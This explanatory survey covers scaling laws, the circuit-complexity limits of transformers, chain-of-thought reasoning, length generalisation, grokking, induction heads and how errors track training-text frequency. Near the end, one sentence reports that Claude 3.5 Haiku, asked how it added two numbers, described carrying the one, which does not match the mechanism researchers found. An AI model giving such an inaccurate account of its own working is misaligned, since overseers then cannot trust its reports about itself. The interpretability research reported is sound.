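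The floor, L₀, is the loss that would remain however large the model became. It exists because the next word cannot always be predicted. Formulas with a floor have the form L = L₀ + c/N^α, and including the floor greatly changes the value of α. Suppose the loss is 2.4, the floor is 1.8, and the remaining 0.6 shrinks with an exponent of 1/3. Doubling the number of weights then reduces the 0.6 to 0.476 and the total to 2.276, a fall of 5 per cent. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076, in a formula without a floor, gives the same fall. The higher exponents therefore do not mean that models began to improve faster. The two formulas differ noticeably only over a wide range of model sizes, because the one with a floor levels off while the other continues towards zero.

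Recent measurements confirm these forecasts. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) applies the method to networks whose units send pulses instead of continuous values. A curve fitted at four computing budgets predicted a loss of 2.74 for a model with ten times the largest budget, and the trained model reached 2.76. However, architecture can affect the exponent. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports changes to the transformer that help more as scale increases, and cites Kaplan's finding that transformers have a better exponent than recurrent networks.

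The standard laws also assume that the model trains only on fresh text. When fresh text runs short, engineers reuse what they have, and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the laws by converting reused text into an equivalent amount of fresh text. As the scale grows, the same amount of reused text is equivalent to less fresh text.

### Zipf's law and skills learned in order of use

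One explanation for why the loss follows a power law starts from the fact that word frequencies in text also follow one. Under Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Zipf, the k-th most common word in a large text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common. If a vocabulary of 50,000 words followed the law exactly, the 100 most common words would make up about 46 per cent of the text, and the other 49,900 would make up the rest.

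Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that the skills needed to predict text follow a similar law. A skill here can be a fact, a rule of grammar or a procedure such as adding numbers. They assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently used skills first, and that the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α). Each missing skill adds the same amount to the loss whenever the text calls for it. After n skills, the avoidable loss is therefore proportional to the total frequency of the missing ones:

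Σ_{k>n} k^−(1+α) ≈ ∫_n^∞ k^−(1+α) dk = n^−α / α

With α = 0.1, doubling the number of skills learned, n, multiplies this error by 2^−0.1 = 0.933, a cut of about 7 per cent. Halving the error takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as many skills. The most often needed skills are learned first, so each new skill reduces the error by less than the one before, and rarely needed facts are learned late.

If every skill takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to N and the exponent for model size is α. The exponent for data is different if the model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill. The number of examples of the n-th skill is proportional to D × n^−(1+α), so n grows as D^(1/(1+α)) and the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). The exponent for data should therefore be a little smaller than the one for model size. Kaplan's exponent for model size, 0.076, implies 0.071 for data, but the measured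 value was 0.095. The refitted Chinchilla exponents also differ from the prediction, with 0.26 predicted and 0.37 measured, although Hoffmann's original ones come close to it.

To look for the skills, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 word fragments that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently. They grouped two fragments together when the gradients of the loss on them pointed in similar directions, reasoning that such predictions use the same parts of the network. Many groups made sense, such as one in which the model was continuing a sequence of numbers. In the Pythia family the loss fell with an exponent α of 0.083, so the size of the kth largest group should fall as k^−1.083. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The measurement is therefore consistent with any α from 0.04 to 0.44, which is too wide a range to distinguish Kaplan's exponents from Chinchilla's.

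### Other things that can run out

Nearly the same sum appears in theories that do not mention skills, such as the kernel theory of lazy networks. If the k-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to k^−a and the model has room for m patterns, then the missing patterns contribute about m^−(a−1) to the error. An exponent of 0.3 therefore requires a = 1.3. This theory explains the power law in the error by assuming another in the kernel's eigenvalues, and it requires a fixed kernel, which language models do not have.

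Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed an explanation based on the dimension of the data. If the inputs lie on a surface with d dimensions, and a network with N weights divides this surface into about N patches, the width of each patch is proportional to N^(−1/d). Within a patch, the network approximates the true function with a flat piece, and the error is proportional to the square of the width. The loss is the square of the error, so L ∝ N^(−4/d). On this account, an exponent of 1/3 corresponds to 12 dimensions, and 0.076 to about 53. But text has no obvious dimension to check these numbers against. If the function is built from simple parts, d may be only the largest number of inputs that any one part takes.

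A measured exponent that matches one of these theories is weak evidence for it, because each theory includes a number describing the data that researchers can choose to produce the match. A theory that specifies the exponent in advance is easier to refute.

### Crowded features

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) offer such a theory in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. A language model has to represent more than 50,000 word fragments, and many more concepts, in lists of at most a few thousand numbers. A list of m numbers allows only m directions at right angles to one another, so a model can represent more than m features only by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes errors because activating one feature slightly activates others.

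When the number of features ν is much larger than m, geometry limits how small the overlaps can be. For vectors of length 1, the largest squared dot product between any two of them is at least

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

When a model represents 50,000 features in 1,000 numbers, the squared overlap between features is 0.00098. With 2,000 numbers, it is 0.00048. Doubling the width, meaning the count of numbers, therefore roughly halves the squared overlap. It also roughly halves the loss from crowding, which is roughly proportional to the squared overlaps.

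They tested the argument on a small network that compresses a list of features into m numbers and then tries to recover the list. By adjusting weight decay, they could make the network either ignore the rarer features or squeeze all of them into the m numbers. When it ignored rare features, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, and the exponent was a − 1, as in the kernel theories. When it squeezed them all in, the loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, including some that followed no power law. Extremely uneven frequencies made the loss fall faster, which they explain only roughly.

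In four families of real models, with between about 100 million and 70 billion weights, the squared overlaps of the output vectors fell roughly as 1/m. The loss fell with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, which is close to 1, but the fit was quite flexible because it allowed a different floor for each family and test collection. The small network also has no layers that combine words, so the theory covers only the part of the loss that comes from storing features.

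Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, add two more sources of loss. One comes from depth. If each layer makes a noisy correction of much the same kind, averaging over ℓ layers leaves an error proportional to 1/ℓ. The other comes from unfinished training. As predictions become more confident, the gradients shrink in such a way that the remaining loss falls as the cube root of training time. Together they give

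L = L₀ + c_D / D^(1/3) + c_m / m + c_ℓ / ℓ

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ weights. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as m³, so a loss proportional to 1/m is proportional to N^(−1/3), close to the refitted Chinchilla exponent. Training takes about 6ND operations, and under this loss formula the best way to use more computation is to increase N and D by the same factor, as Hoffmann recommended. The avoidable loss then falls in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the computation, so using ten times as much computation removes about a third of the avoidable loss.

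Liu and Gore show that the formula fits Pythia, Chinchilla and a third family called Farseer, and that a network like Chinchilla works best when its width is about 64 times its depth. Any ratio from 20 to 180 adds less than 5 per cent to the avoidable loss, which would explain why shape made so little difference to Kaplan's models. They conclude that the exponents are fixed and that changes to the text or the design affect only the constants c. The architectures with better exponents are evidence against the strict version of this claim, although Liu and Gore allow that other designs could belong to a different class. Pythia is also a weak test of the width and depth terms because it has only eight model sizes.

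They also argue that the number of training steps limits the loss more than the supply of new text does, so reusing text should keep helping. But reused text helps less at larger scales, which suggests that this benefit has limits.

### Predicting an exponent from the text

If exponents depend on the text, researchers should be able to calculate them from the text before training. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for the exponent of data in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They start from the hierarchical structure of text, in which words are nested in phrases, phrases in sentences and sentences in stories.

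Hierarchy makes distant words more closely related than they would be in a simple chain. If each word depended only on the previous one, and each step kept three quarters of the relation, words 32 places apart would retain 0.75^32, or about 0.0001, of it. If the same words were instead at the ends of a tree in which every branch splits in two, the path between words 32 places apart would go up about 5 levels and down 5, so they would retain 0.75^10, or about 0.056. In general, the relation in such a tree falls as a power of the distance n, which is n^−0.83 in this example.

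Cagnetta and colleagues write the strength of the relation between words n places apart as n^−β. A model can use the word n places back only if this strength exceeds the random error in the counts, which is about 1/√P for P fragments of training text. The model can therefore look back about P^(1/(2β)) places. With β = 0.88, ten times as much text lets it look back 3.7 times as far.

If a perfect predictor could see only the last n fragments, its loss would exceed the floor by an amount proportional to n^−γ. This is also a power law. Combining the two power laws, with no adjustable constants in the theory, gives an avoidable loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)), provided the model quickly learns to use the fragments within its reach.

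They measured γ and β on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained transformers with about 98 million weights on increasing amounts of text from each.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (value of looking further back) | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β (fading of relations with distance) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
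| Predicted exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured on the 5 smallest training sets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured on the 8 smallest | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured on the 12 smallest | 0.149 to 0.175 | not available |

The predictions are good, and the two collections differ in the direction the theory implies. With more text, the TinyStories exponent gradually falls below the prediction, as Cagnetta and colleagues expect once the model can look back as far as its input allows.

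The prediction is not made entirely in advance, however. Counting words gives β, but there are far too many possible passages to find γ by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues obtained it from the losses of their best-trained models. Different kinds of model gave about the same γ, which supports their view that γ is a property of the text. The tests also used contexts of only a few tens of fragments, whereas current models take in hundreds of thousands.

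An exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 is about half the 1/3 that fits Chinchilla. Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories describe different stages of training: early on, predictions are spread over many words and the exponent depends on the text, while later they are concentrated on a few words and the exponent is 1/3. Part of the gap may also arise because Cagnetta and colleagues fitted their learning curves without subtracting a floor. Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues complicated matters in 2026 by finding power laws in models trained on random walks, which contain no obvious power law.

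### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

All these laws describe an average over many predictions, and an average can fall smoothly while each part of it changes abruptly. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem where this happens. The network receives 100 random bits and a signal that selects one of 500 tasks. Each task is to determine whether three particular bits contain an odd number of ones. Task frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. On any single task, networks below a certain size learned almost nothing, while larger ones solved it. That size differed from task to task, and the total loss fell smoothly, at about the rate the skill-by-skill theory predicts.

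The pattern is less tidy in real text. As the Pythia models grew, their loss on most word fragments fell gradually over several sizes, and dropped suddenly on only some. The theory can explain the gradual cases by assuming that those predictions use many skills. Michaud and colleagues concede that learning may instead be smooth, and that some of the sudden drops may be noise, since they had only one training run at each size.

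In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to the difficulty of forecasting what they called emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In one of their examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion weights, when accuracy rose sharply. Extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

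Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps often come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten fragments and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score for complete answers rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent. When Schaeffer's group gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the same GPT-3 answers showed steady improvement. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

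This explains many of the jumps, but a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters to a user. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also reported in 2024 that on certain tasks, even on a continuous measure, models do no better than guessing until their loss on ordinary text falls below a threshold. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, so loss predicted performance better than size did. The threshold had to be found by experiment.

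The skill-by-skill theory suggests that a model should improve suddenly at a task that depends on one skill, or on several it learns at about the same time, and gradually at a task whose skills it learns at different stages. Predicting when a model will manage a task would require estimating how often the training text calls for those skills. Nobody has a reliable list of a language model's skills, so testing smaller models directly is more practical for now. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning small models on a task can sometimes reveal whether models trained with up to four times the computation will be able to do it.

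## What a transformer can compute and what it learns to compute

Scaling laws predict a model's average loss, but not whether it will succeed at a particular task. For tasks with an exact rule, such as copying a string or multiplying two numbers, theorists can sometimes prove that no transformer of a given kind can do the task on long inputs. When the proofs don't rule out a task, whether a transformer learns it still depends on training.

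### Why universal approximation explains little

George Cybenko proved in 1989 that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, as closely as one likes, if it has enough units. Chulhee Yun and colleagues later proved a similar theorem for transformers. People often cite these results to explain why neural networks work.

The theorem puts no limit on how many units count as "enough". For example, a network can compute parity, which means deciding whether a list of 100 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, by using one hidden unit for each list whose answer is "yes". This takes 2^99 units, or about 6 × 10^29. Another network adds up the list and passes the total through a zigzag curve that is high at odd numbers and low at even ones, which takes only about 100 units. Both networks are consistent with the theorem, which doesn't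 determine which of them, if either, gradient descent will find.

It also fixes the length of the input, whereas a language model reads texts of many lengths. Complexity theorists therefore study what a single transformer, with fixed weights and a fixed number of layers, can compute on inputs of every length.

### The limits of a single pass

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a list of n swaps. One person can find where each cup ends up by following the swaps in order, which takes n steps. A team can work faster by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and twenty for a million. No known method takes the same number of rounds for every n, unless the team grows enormously. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it has a fixed number of rounds.

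Theorists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, so it can check whether most of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass if its numbers have a precision of about log n bits for an input of n word fragments. For a million word fragments, that is a small multiple of 20 bits, which is enough to point to any position but not to store the whole text in one list of numbers. Attention adds up n weighted values, and threshold circuits can do this in a fixed number of layers. Each transformer layer therefore becomes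 a fixed number of circuit layers, and so does the whole transformer, because it has a fixed number of layers itself. David Chiang showed in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) that the limit holds even at a precision far higher than is practical.

TC⁰ includes sorting, counting, and adding or multiplying two long numbers. It probably doesn't include the cup problem or working out whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and if-then rules.

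These limits apply to sufficiently long inputs. They do not prevent a transformer with dozens of layers from following 1,024 swaps, and Merrill and Sabharwal stress that a large model could solve hard problems on short inputs. They suspect that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer has similar limits. If so, the parallelism that makes huge models affordable also limits the depth of their computation. They also mention, without evidence, that the limits might help by ruling out solutions that would not generalise.

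### Written steps as extra computation

A language model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps. Each fragment it produces joins the input for the next pass, so a model that writes 1,000 fragments before its answer has run its layers 1,000 times. In the cup problem, it can write down the arrangement after each swap. Each step then needs only the last arrangement and the next swap, which a few layers can handle. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought.

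Its power depends on its length. The table simplifies the known results collected in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). Its rows for n steps and for any power of n assume a simplified attention that averages equally over the best-matching positions.

| Written steps for an input of length n | Precision | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None, or about log n | A fixed number of bits | At most AC⁰, which lacks threshold gates and cannot even take a majority vote |
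| None, or about log n | About log n bits | At most TC⁰ |
| About n | About log n bits | At most those an ordinary algorithm solves in about n² steps |
| Any power of n | About log n bits | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary algorithm solves in a power of n steps |
| No limit | About log n bits | Anything a computer can compute |

The result about P comes from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The proofs make the transformer simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. At each step the transformer outputs the machine's state, the symbol the machine writes on the tape and the direction it moves. The transformer has no tape, so it reconstructs the current symbol from these outputs. It adds up all the past moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was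 there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then.

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that about n written steps are enough to solve the cup problem. They also used this idea to explain why a model answers better when a prompt merely asks it to think step by step, or gives it worked examples whose reasoning is wrong. Neither prompt adds correct information about the task, but both make the model write more before it answers.

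That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a model can also write a lot of text that doesn't help. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them. Long chains are also fragile. If each step is right with probability 0.999 and a single mistake ruins the answer, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds only 37 per cent of the time.

### The conjectures after the proofs of 2026

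Most of these limits depend on unproved conjectures. If TC⁰ turned out to equal P, one pass could in principle handle the if-then rules. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question. An online collection of open problems also listed, in its entry *TC0 wires*, the narrower question of whether TC⁰ differs from NC¹, the class that contains the cup problem.

Since then AI systems have proved many theorems in this field. In *Open No More*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) described 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, which solve 372 major open problems. One manuscript shows that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. Fortnow judged that none of the results brings anyone closer to settling whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

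The proof in November that VP ≠ VNP comes closer to the transformer results because it concerns the permanent, which Merrill and Sabharwal list among the problems out of reach. To compute the permanent of a square table, one picks an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products over all possible choices. The theorem shows that no circuit of polynomial size can compute the permanent using only additions and multiplications. But ordinary circuits work on bits and may be much more powerful. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the theorem neither implies the corresponding limit for ordinary circuits nor provides a technique for proving it.

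The result for the permanent, though, does not depend on a conjecture. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that TC⁰ circuits cannot compute the permanent if a very fast program can describe the circuits, and Chiang's circuits for transformers meet that condition.

In October, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that deciding whether a logical formula can be true takes time exponential in the number of variables. Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues had relied on a stronger version in 2022 to argue that no algorithm can compute attention in much less than quadratic time, so their argument now rests on a false premise. The refutation changes little in practice for now. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is no better than trying every possibility until a formula has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses. The limits on what a transformer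 can compute in a single pass never depended on the hypothesis.

Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is 96 per cent confident that P ≠ NP and thinks a proof could come at any time. Fortnow expects none in his lifetime. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he uses neural networks to show how poorly people understand computation, writing that "we have no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do". A proof that P ≠ NP would establish that one pass of a transformer cannot decide for every logical formula whether it can be true, since TC⁰ lies inside P. It would not settle the case of the if-then rules, which needs a proof that TC⁰ ≠ P.

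### Short programs and longer inputs

Copying a string is easily within TC⁰, but transformers trained to copy short strings often fail on longer ones. Whether a certain kind of short program can do the task predicts this failure better than whether the task is in TC⁰.

In 2021, Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. One operation selects positions that meet a condition and combines their contents, as attention does. Others transform the contents of each position separately, as the remaining layers do. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Hattie Zhou and colleagues defined a restricted version, RASP-L, whose programs can compare positions or move to the next one but cannot do general arithmetic on them. They conjecture that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program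 solves the task at every length.

Consider copying a string without repeated symbols, such as

S c a f b S

where S marks the start of the string and then the start of the copy. The program finds the earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs whatever came after it. The current symbol S gives c, then c gives a, a gives f, and f gives b. This works at any length, because the rule never mentions how far back to look.

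Now let symbols repeat, as in

S a b a c S

The copy starts correctly with a. But the string contains two earlier a's, one followed by b and one by c, so the program cannot determine which to output. Matching the last two symbols would work here, since "S a" occurs only once before, but longer strings also contain repeated pairs. A random string of 100 zeros and ones has nearly 5,000 pairs of positions, and the ten symbols before each position match in about one pair in 1,024. So even a program that matches ten symbols will usually encounter four or five ambiguous cases. Looking back a fixed distance doesn't work either, because the right distance depends on the length of the string.

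Xinting Huang and colleagues proved the conjecture for a related language, C-RASP, in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024). C-RASP programs count the earlier positions that have some property and compare the counts. A program can tell whether a list has more ones than zeros by comparing two counts, and this works at every length. No program can copy strings with repeated symbols at every length, because later positions get information about earlier ones only through a fixed number of counts. Fifty counts of up to 1,000 hold at most about 500 bits of information, but a random string of 1,000 zeros and ones contains 1,000 bits.

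The theorem covers an idealised learner that prefers simple solutions and trains on longer and longer inputs. If the task has a C-RASP program, the learner settles on one algorithm that works at all lengths. Otherwise, as *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains, longer inputs require a larger model or larger weights, so a solution learned from short inputs is unlikely to carry over. For parity, the zigzag curve for 100 inputs has about 100 bends, and the curve for 200 inputs needs about 200. Training on short lists gives the network no reason to add the extra bends.

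Experiments broadly match these predictions. The table gives results of Zhou's group, as *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) summarises them.

| Task | RASP-L program that works at every length | Result on inputs longer than in training |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol | Yes | Generalises |
| Copying without repeats | Yes | Generalises |
| Copying with repeats | None known | Fails |
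| Parity | None known | Fails |
| Addition | None known | Fails |

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports a test of transformers on simple formal languages, where the task is to recognise strings that follow a fixed pattern. The models were trained on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages with a C-RASP program and declined steadily with length for the others, regardless of the random starting weights. The theory predicts which group a language falls into but not how fast accuracy will drop.

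The prediction can depend on how the transformer represents positions. For example, a program that can only count cannot decide whether a string of a's has even length, but a program that can test whether each position is odd or even can do it. All these tasks are in TC⁰, so the circuit limits do not distinguish between them.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that RASP describes what a transformer can express more than what it will learn. According to the paper, a large network with random weights mixes many computations chaotically, so a task with a short RASP program may still be hard to learn. Parity, whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of 1s, illustrates a separate obstacle to learning. If even one bit is missing, both answers are equally likely, so learning part of the rule doesn't improve the network's predictions.

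Still, the RASP account suggests repairs. Zhou's group put matching labels in front of the digits in an addition problem, so that 54 + 37 became "a5 b4 + a3 b7". The labels let the model find each digit by matching, as unique symbols do in copying. With these labels and a suitable format for the written steps, the models added much longer numbers than they had trained on. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* reports better results on addition, parity and copying from running the same layers repeatedly, more times for longer problems.

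### Multiplication and counting letters

Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multiplication in *Faith and Fate* (2023). GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew. They also trained GPT-3 further on a huge set of multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones.

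The wrong answers often began and ended with the right digits. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and its first digits depend mostly on their first digits, so a model can learn these from common patterns. The middle digits are harder because, for two four-digit numbers, the middle column adds four digit products and a carry that depends on the columns to its right. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched pieces of calculations they had seen instead of learning the general procedure.

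Since multiplication is in TC⁰, the limits on a single pass do not explain this failure. Yuntian Deng and colleagues showed in 2024 that the obstacle is training, at least for numbers of moderate size. They first trained GPT-2 small to write out the intermediate steps, then removed the steps a few at a time while training continued. The final model multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99 per cent accuracy without writing out any steps. The same network, trained in the standard way on questions and answers, did not get beyond four-digit numbers. Suitable weights therefore exist, but ordinary gradient descent does not reach them from the usual starting point.

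Models fail at counting letters for a different reason. Many models once answered that "strawberry" contains two r's. A model may receive this word as three fragments, such as "st", "raw" and "berry", each represented by an entry in a list of embeddings. The input doesn't show that "berry" has two r's, so the model has to learn the spelling of each fragment from places where the training text spells words out.

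Splitting words into fragments only partly explains these failures. Tairan Fu and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the models they tested could recognise which letters a word contains but could not count them. Errors increased with word length and, above all, with the number of letters that occur more than once. The word's frequency in text made little difference, although in other tasks models do better when the right answer is common.

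Written reasoning helps with both tasks. A model can spell out a word, so that each letter becomes its own fragment, and keep a running count. It can write down the partial products of a multiplication, or use a calculator instead.

The gap between answering at once and reasoning first remains large. Ryan Greenblatt estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, without written reasoning, could solve about half of the mathematics problems that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. A year later, models that reason at length are doing research. Aaronson quotes Sanjeev Khanna and colleagues, who credit the main ideas of a new algorithm for a decades-old problem about networks entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at high-effort settings. The failures of 2023 are poor evidence of what a current system can do with time and tools, but they still show how little a network may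 learn when it is trained only on answers.

### Networks that learn an exact method

Some small networks do learn a general procedure, and researchers have reverse-engineered a few of them. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported training small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. A network trained on half of all division problems modulo 97 fitted those examples within about 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half stayed low. After about a million steps, it solved nearly all the unseen problems. This delayed jump in test accuracy is called grokking.

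Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network turns each number a into waves, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/113. It then combines the waves of a and b with a school identity,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

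and gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the cosine of zero is 1.

On a 12-hour clock with w = 30 degrees, 9 and 5 become 270 and 150 degrees. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. With 113 numbers, one slow wave hardly separates the right answer, which scores 1, from its neighbours, which score 0.998. The network separates them better by adding several waves of different speeds. A wave 40 times as fast gives the neighbours a score of −0.61, so their total from the two waves is 0.39, against 2 for the right answer.

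Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's computation. The network failed when they removed the few wave speeds it relied on, but still worked when they removed everything else. The wave method had developed gradually during the long period in which test accuracy barely moved. Accuracy jumped at the end, when weight decay had removed the memorised answers. Memorising 3,800 examples takes larger weights than one general rule, so here weight decay, which penalises large weights, led the network to the rule.

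Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design lead it to learn a different procedure for the same sums. Knowing the task and the data is therefore not enough to predict which algorithm a network will learn.

### How far this explains a large model

Induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022, are the best-known example of an algorithm that also appears in language models. The algorithm needs two attention layers. In the earlier layer, a head copies information about each fragment to the position after it. In the later layer, the induction head attends to positions whose preceding fragment matches the current one, and raises the probability of the fragment there. After "Mr Dursley … Mr", it predicts "Dursley". This is the same program that copies strings without repeats.

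Olsson's group found that induction heads form suddenly, early in training, just as models get much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Models with a single attention layer show no such jump. In small models, switching off the heads removed much of this ability. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and the group only suggested that the heads account for most of the ability.

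Pretraining strengthens some of these mechanisms more than others. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* reports that pretrained models are better at retrieving the text that follows a given fragment than the text that precedes it. Further training removed this difference on tasks where the theory guarantees generalisation to longer inputs.

A learned algorithm can also work only on the kind of data it was trained on. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) studied a simplified transformer with one linear attention layer in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. Each prompt lists pairs of x and y related by a hidden rule such as y = wx, and the model must predict y for a new x. They proved that gradient descent with tiny steps, starting from suitable random weights, finds the best weights for this layer, and that the trained model predicts nearly as well as the best linear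 rule.

When the input is a single number x, the layer averages the products xy over the prompt, which gives w times the average of x². It then divides by the typical average of x² in training. If the x values in a new prompt are twice as large, the average of x² is four times as large, and the prediction is four times too big. Ordinary least squares avoids this by dividing by the prompt's own average. Training the layer on prompts of many different scales did not fix the problem, because the layer still has only one fixed correction. Larger transformers with the usual nonlinear layers did better, especially after such varied training.

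Studies of arithmetic in full language models have reached different conclusions. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three models with six to eight billion weights represent numbers partly as waves and add them by a method like Nanda's. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had concluded in 2024 that models use no single algorithm for arithmetic, but many small rules of thumb, such as units that respond when the answer falls in a certain range. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found something in between in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the rough size of the sum along one path, works out its last digit along another, and combines the two. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the one, which doesn't match the method the researchers found.

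These accounts are hard to extend to everything a large model does. Nanda and colleagues could check the method against all 12,769 possible inputs to their network. Nobody can test a language model on every possible input. Researchers trace its mechanisms one behaviour at a time, usually after they know whether the model succeeds or fails at it.

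## How errors follow the frequencies of the training text

Researchers can predict some of a language model's failures from how it was trained, without tracing its mechanisms. The model learned to predict the next word, mostly in text from the internet. It should therefore do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text and when the task is common on the internet. This should hold even when an exact rule determines the answer, regardless of how likely the answer is as text.

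### Ciphers, acronyms and lists

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested these predictions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks. One was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "How are you" into "Ipx bsf zpv". The prompt gave the shift and a decoded example, and the procedure is the same for every message.

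The researchers needed messages that differed only in how likely they were as text. They took 100 sentences from a news site as the likely set. To make a less likely set, they used another language model to replace some words with improbable ones of the same length, producing sentences such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words of those sentences to make the least likely set. When the messages were encoded by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the likely ones and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones.

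They also compared common tasks with rare ones that are no more complicated. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in both kinds of comparison.

| Task | Likely or common case | Unlikely or rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message with a shift of 13 | 51% (normal sentence) | 13% (shuffled words) |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% (normal sentence) | 53% (shuffled words) |
| Translate from Pig Latin, which moves a word's first consonants to its end and adds "ay" | 83% (normal sentence) | 28% (shuffled words) |
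| Decode a normal sentence | 76% (shift of 3) | 2% (shift of 2) |
| Form an acronym | 76% (first letters) | 3% (second letters) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical order) | 32% (reverse order) |
| Multiply and add | 33% (9/5 and 32, Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 0% (7/5 and 31) |

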